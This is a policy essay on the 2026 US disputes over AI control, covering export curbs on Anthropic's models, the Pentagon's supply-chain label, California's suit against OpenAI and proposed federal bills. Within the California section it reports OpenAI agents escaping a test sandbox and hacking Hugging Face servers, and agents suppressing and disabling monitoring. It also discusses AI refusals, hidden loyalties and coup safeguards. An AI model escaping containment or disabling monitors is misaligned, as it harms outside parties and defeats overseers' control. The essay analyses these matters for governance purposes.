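On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for the AI models best at hacking. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models the framework covered. Under the order's terms, nothing in this part of it authorised a mandatory licence for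 releasing a model.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. His letter said the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

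Officials apparently feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned of this. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right. Bloomberg obtained and printed the letter four days later.

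On June 26, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Commerce withdrew its controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable by the next day, according to Bove (2026). Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

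### Why no court ruled on the letter

In this dispute the executive checked a company while almost no one held it in check, even though its legal case was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if somebody "releases" the technology itself. Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer, not the model's weights or code.

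Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But under Commerce's rules, it isn't an export to give a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce said three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have it.

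When Trump signed the June order, Just Security predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. But it dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. That left open whether Commerce had the power to act.

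A short order can therefore escape review and still change how other companies behave. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the letter implicitly threatened every developer, which made the framework "voluntary" in name only. It notes that OpenAI waited for the government's approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely in July. The think tank often criticises Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, also describes a de facto licensing system.

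The administration disputes that description. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) quotes a White House official who said the administration does not approve releases. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials had begun to decide which companies got early access, a choice developers used to make.

Officials finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether developers could share models with foreign governments.

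Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election. Nobody has reported this happening, but it would be hard to detect under an unpublished framework. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that officials can demand concessions that have little to do with safety, because a company earns nothing from a model while it waits for approval.

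The June letter may still have been justified. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted similarly, and that the executive may need to stop a dangerous model quickly. Someone might misuse such a model within hours, too soon for Congress to pass a law. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to require a fair and transparent process. The letter's weakness is that Commerce never had to justify it to anyone who could overrule it.

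### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The second dispute began with a contract that let the military use Anthropic's Claude models but prohibited using them for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, describes what followed. Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the new term, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". The department then gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

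An agency that applies the label can end its contract with the supplier and, under a 2018 law, stop its contractors from using the supplier in their work for the agency. Congress defined the risk behind the label as the chance that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to spy on, disrupt or interfere with its use. That definition most obviously fits a foreign spy who hides a flaw in a router, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract.

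In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three appeals judges nevertheless upheld Hegseth's decision on September 25. They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The judges rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because they thought the department had acted over a contract term, not over the company's support for AI regulation.

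A federal court in California, however, had sided with Anthropic over a parallel designation under another law, finding that designation to be retaliation for the company's speech. That ruling could not cancel the designation under the 2018 law, because Congress sent all challenges to such decisions straight to the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic could therefore remain excluded under the 2018 law despite its win in California.

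On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with the California one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply chain risk. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

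Competitors did little to support Anthropic's position. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic. A supplier's refusal restrains the military only if other suppliers refuse too. However, some OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers.

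It is hard to say which side was the check in this case. AI could remove the protection that reluctant soldiers gave South Korea. A model that won't help with mass surveillance might restore some of it. But soldiers decide for themselves whether to refuse, while a model's refusals depend largely on how a company trained it. If companies could insist on any limits they liked, a few unelected executives could decide what a democracy's armed forces may do.

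A ruling for Anthropic would protect limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, but it might also protect a company whose limits served its owner's politics. A ruling for the government would keep elected officials in charge of the military, but it would also let a president punish a supplier for refusing to provide AI for every use that the president's lawyers consider legal.

The court could reduce this conflict by treating the contract separately from the security-risk label. An army doesn't have to buy software whose limits it dislikes. But the 2018 law allows the label only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and choosing another supplier would be less intrusive. The government can answer that switching suppliers would not have kept Claude out of its contractors' systems, but it could have prohibited Claude in its contracts with them without declaring an American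 company a security risk.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In the third dispute, California tried to check OpenAI. In July 2026, the company's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated and then sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on November 16.

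Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports Bonta's two main claims, that OpenAI deceived the public about the safety of its models and that its practices are a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal term for something that harms or endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change those practices and give up the profits from them. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security.

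OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so it matters less to Hugging Face whether other companies have the same problem.

California could sue without a new law from Congress or the president's permission. Madison valued the states as a second safeguard against rulers, and here a state tried to restrain a private company.

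A public nuisance suit may be slow, however. A California county brought one against lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and it ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. AI companies replace their leading models within months. A judge can issue temporary orders much sooner, but would have to decide what safe development requires before hearing all the evidence.

The suit also relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October report that AI agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Other companies may decide it is safer to publish less, or they may disclose more because hiding such problems would leave them more exposed to a claim of deception if the problems came out.

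A victory for California would show that existing law can reach a developer whose models harm outsiders. It would also encourage other attorneys general, most of whom are elected politicians, to use nuisance law against AI companies. One might use it to stop reckless testing, and another to pressure a company over its chatbot's answers about abortion or immigration. The First Amendment would give the company a strong defence in at least the second case.

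If OpenAI wins, Hugging Face could still sue over its own losses, but the public would depend more on federal officials to control developers. Those officials may have other priorities, and the disputes over Anthropic show how they can use their power over a company.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's own staff know about problems long before a regulator or a court does. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that became public by October 2. A week later the company said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

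The researchers dispute OpenAI's reasons for firing them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Korbak it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

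The public can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information was involved. A company has legitimate secrets, and details of how an AI agent broke into a server could help criminals. But outsiders can't tell a justified dismissal from retaliation if the employer investigates, decides and keeps the evidence. The three sent their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which are part of the same company.

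Statutes offer some protection to whistleblowers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, forbids large developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or some people inside the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so an employee who tells METR more than the company permits may have a weaker legal claim than one who goes to the government.

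Staff have had far more power when nearly all of them acted together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff thus defeated the board, which was the company's main formal check on its chief executive. Three researchers have no such leverage, and even a mass resignation will harm a company less if AI does more of its research.

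METR was harder to silence because it did not work for OpenAI and had published its report on the attack in August. But it could investigate only because OpenAI had allowed it to. The dismissed researchers urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors, but a company can break a promise more easily than it can break a law.

### Who would have to persuade Congress?

Court rulings on these disputes also determine who needs Congress to act. If a court decides that the president already has the power to withdraw an AI model by letter, anyone who wants to limit that power needs a new law, which the president can veto.

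If the court decides that the president lacks the power, the administration needs the new law, which developers can defeat by winning over 41 senators or a majority of the House. In the meantime, the government may have no quick way to stop a dangerous model, unless officials find another statute to rely on, as Trump did for his tariffs.

Either ruling therefore gives one powerful minority the advantage of the status quo. The first favours the president and a few senior officials, and the second favours the owners of a few companies, so a judge who worries about only one of these groups will miss the risk from the other.

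Rulings about procedure can avoid some of this difficulty. In its rehearing request, Anthropic argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the 2018 law normally requires before a decision. The law lets an agency delay both for urgent national security reasons, and the appeals judges found that Anthropic got a fair hearing afterwards. If the full court disagreed on that point alone, the Pentagon could still exclude a dangerous supplier, but it would first have to tell the supplier why and consider its answer.

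Swiss councils treated immigrants better than voters had, probably because the councils had to give reasons that a court could review. A similar duty would have helped in June, when Anthropic lost its two best models without learning exactly what officials thought was wrong with them. The duty would work only if a judge could hear the case before the government withdrew the order and the customer dropped the suit, but it would not require an outside veto over every urgent decision.

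## Which new safeguards are proposed, and whom would they empower?

Most proposed safeguards for AI give someone the power to block something, so they raise the same questions as a second chamber or a president's veto: who holds the power, what it can block, what happens if nobody uses it, and who might capture it.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One proposal would build the power to refuse into AI agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article in the Fordham Law Review, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that these agents should serve their users loyally, but only within the law. In government and other high-stakes settings, an agent would have to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse orders to break them. O'Keefe and his colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

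Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating each law into code, which is practical only for simple rules. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI can now read statutes in ordinary language. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents. Nobody can jail an AI system, so its developer has to build in obedience to the law beforehand.

Having AI refuse unlawful orders works as a safeguard even if nobody brings a case. If a president told robots to keep legislators out of their chamber, the robots would refuse. But somebody has to decide what counts as unlawful. If the AI accepted the opinions of government lawyers, a president could appoint lawyers who would approve any order. If it relied on its own reading of the law, the company that trained it would have shaped that reading. A court would be more neutral, but the order might take effect before the court ruled.

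Military law offers a compromise. American soldiers may generally presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An AI that followed this rule would probably refuse an order to stop a parliament from voting to end martial law, but help collect a tariff whose legal basis was in dispute.

Requiring AI to follow the law would protect a country much better against a sudden coup than against gradual erosion of its checks and balances. Orbán's government acted mostly through laws that parliament had validly passed, and law-following AI would have carried them out. The requirement also would not protect a vulnerable minority from an unjust law. Many Northerners broke the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 to help people escape from slavery, and law-following AI would have refused to help them.

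Forethought describes another gap using a hypothetical company that trains AI to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the AI to have ethical limits too, but managers object that these would reduce productivity. If the head of the company then asks the AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next system, and no law forbids it, the AI complies. Forethought therefore recommends a separate rule that AI used for AI research must refuse to insert hidden loyalties or help anyone get around security.

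### Rules that companies write for their own AI

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, goes further than the law. It asks Claude to refuse, as a soldier or an official might, to help people concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also forbids Claude, without exception, from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

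Under Anthropic's constitution, legitimacy depends on whether people gain power through a process widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. By these criteria, some of what Orbán did legally could count as illegitimate. But the legitimacy of a new way of nominating judges is much harder to assess than its legality, and Anthropic leaves that judgement to a model it has trained. An AI system that simply follows the law might help to erode a democracy, but having it judge legitimacy gives a private company some say over what an elected government may do.

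Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining by the company's official decision-makers, because training can go wrong and people must be able to fix the results. So Claude may refuse an order from Anthropic, but it should not prevent Anthropic from training a successor that would obey. By contrast, a president who replaces a colonel for refusing an order may find that the new colonel refuses too.

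Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to keep its own leadership from misusing Claude, and wants to make them easier for outsiders to trust. Its constitution for Claude applies only to its general-access models and not to some specialised ones, an important exception because armed forces are likely to want specialised models.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

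Rules like these guard against AI that escapes its operators' control, but somebody still has to decide who should have that control. A plotter with the power to shut down AI systems could switch off those guarding a parliament.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and companies, with checks and balances among all four. They claim that AI now exercises power of its own, not that it is a person. But a company can retrain its AI, so the AI is not a reliable check on that company.

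Congress could instead require every supplier of military AI to build in the same refusals. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company that insists on them can lose its government business. Legislators would write the rule, courts would interpret it, and outside testers could look for hidden exceptions. A legislature loyal to the president could still weaken the rule, but it would have to do so in public.

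### Dividing control among several people

Other safeguards aim to keep any one person from controlling too much AI. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to have security strong enough to keep even their own senior executives from using versions of their models without safeguards. They propose that independent groups test the models and that auditors inspect the training data and code for hidden loyalties.

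A related proposal would require several people to approve the most dangerous uses. Suppose three officials decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of approving an unlawful use and a 10 percent chance of refusing a lawful one.

| Approval needed | Chance that an unlawful use goes ahead | Chance that a lawful use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 10 percent | 10 percent |
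| Any two of the three | 2.8 percent | 2.8 percent |
| All three | 0.1 percent | 27.1 percent |

Requiring all three to approve makes sense before robots may act against people in the capital, because the ordinary police are still available if an official wrongly refuses. It makes much less sense for shooting down missiles, where a wrong refusal could kill thousands.

The benefit also depends on the independence of the people whose consent is required. At least two American officers must turn keys to launch a land-based nuclear missile. This guards against a rogue officer but not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent and whom both officers must obey. In Tsebelis's terms, an official who always agrees with the president is "absorbed", meaning that the official's veto adds no constraint. The same would be true of three officials who all relied on one AI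 system for advice.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It answers that a leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces technically, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never try to. This is a good answer for opportunists, but a leader who already has a plan can start by replacing the supplier.

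### Capable AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

Forethought also wants developers to share their most capable AI with several independent groups, and governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Congress reduced its own technical expertise in 1995, when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology.

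Sharing AI helps those who already have a veto use it well, though it gives nobody a new one. If nobody acts, the executive keeps the head start that the June 2026 order gives it. Congress could require developers to give legislators, courts and auditors access at the same time as the executive. The minority party's staff would need their own access, since the majority may not want to investigate a president from its own party.

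The companies could also capture this safeguard, because a legislature would buy its AI from the businesses it is meant to oversee. The legislature would need at least two suppliers and its own experts to compare the AI systems' answers.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give the federal government formal power to block dangerous AI models. None had become law when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced AI, without overriding stronger state laws.

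The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and records that the House sent the bill to two committees on July 23. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised it. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but he and Trahan are still talking.

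The July version relied on independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), each of the largest developers would have to retain one. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

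The bill would also limit the Secretary's power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

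Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Still, the controls on its models lasted only 18 days, so a baseless provisional order could keep a model off the market for longer than that unless the hearing was very quick. Officials could also try to avoid the limits by giving another reason, such as export control.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and it excluded lawful federal activity. A bloodless seizure of power would therefore usually fall outside the definition. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could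 bring those models under the law.

The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in the Senate on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

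The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released its outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

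The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in the work. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That power is directly relevant to the danger of a company head replacing most of the staff with obedient AI. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

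The bills differ in who could most easily capture the safeguards they propose. A private organisation that a developer hires has some reason to please it. The July bill tried to limit this with conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing the licence, and a yearly report to Congress on the organisations' independence. Government testers don't depend on the developer for business, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five leading laboratories, they might also be faster and more independent. Discussing an OpenAI plan, it warns that a requirement to test models before release will work only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

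But government testers work for the executive branch, and all three bills rely on the department whose secretary signed the June letter. Under the July bill, that secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, would appoint the new regulator without a Senate vote. Congress might prefer a commission whose members the president couldn't dismiss, but the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two such boards while their lawsuits continued.

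### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on October 16. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that under this draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

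Outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would override state laws on advanced AI and keep state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did think its provisions on companies' security and automated AI research were better than FRONTIER's.

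Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* drew attention to the draft's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The July version of FRONTIER used nearly the same figures.

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger safeguards in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much more capable model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

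| Proposal | Who could block a model | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Commerce Secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | The model stays in use |
| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator | The developer can't release the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | The developer can release the model if it has been through testing and meets the standards |
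| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The model stays in use |
| Amodei's plan | The government, which could block risky training | Training continues, with a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

### Approval first, or a court order afterwards

Under any of these proposals, the government could end up blocking the same model, but the proposals differ in who gains from delay. If a developer needs approval, officials can keep the model off the market by doing nothing. They don't have to prove that it is dangerous, and they can ask for favours while the company waits. If the government needs a court order, the model stays available until a court orders otherwise, so the developer gains from every adjournment. The government also has to gather the evidence, much of which the developer holds.

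Suppose a decision takes 60 days under either rule and one new model in 50 is too dangerous to release. If approval comes first, the public waits 60 days for each of the 49 safe models. If the government has to go to court, the public is exposed to the dangerous one for 60 days. Requiring approval is therefore better if a day of that exposure does more than 49 times as much harm as a day's wait for a safe model. That seems plausible for a model that can break into well-defended networks, and very unlikely for one that is slightly better at translation.

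An emergency order lies between the two. The model is available until the Secretary acts, but the Secretary can act within hours and justify the order later. This reduces the damage a dangerous model can do, but a mistaken order harms the developer and its customers until it expires or somebody overturns it.

A rule that covers only public release can also make exclusive access worse. If officials refuse to approve a model but its developer and the agencies that tested it keep using it, the public is safer from criminals, but a few people have better AI than everyone else. This makes the provisions on internal use important. The July version of FRONTIER let the Secretary suspend internal use, and SAFE would require tests before internal use begins.

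### Too strong or too weak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit, often rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable when a company drafts the law that would govern it.

Supporters of regulation can reply that a law need not burden small companies. The July version of FRONTIER applied its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years. A compulsory wait would also slow Anthropic. But if every leading company has to wait equally long, the one in front stays in front, so Sacks's worry remains. Blocking a statute also benefits the administration that Sacks advises, which can go on deciding informally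 who gets new models.

Safety advocates made the opposite complaint about Anthropic's October draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A month before the leak, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had written to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, not the companies.

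Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Hashim thinks the draft shows a company protecting itself after an erratic government targeted it. That is a fair reason to want an independent judge, but it doesn't justify telling the judge to consider only one side's harms.

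Sacks and the advocates could both be right, because a law can be too weak to stop a large company from releasing a dangerous model and still cost a small company more than it can afford.

They also disagree about how much power to leave the states. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called FRONTIER's June predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. If only one department can stop a model, a company or a president needs to capture only that department. Developers object that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, and a state's attorney general may also have political motives. Leaving the states free to add rules protects the public better if the main danger is that federal officials do nothing, but it gives a developer little help against officials who abuse their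 power.

Congress may not act soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Even in the new Senate, a bill will probably need some Republican votes, and Trump could veto it. Meanwhile, the executive is making its own rules. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.
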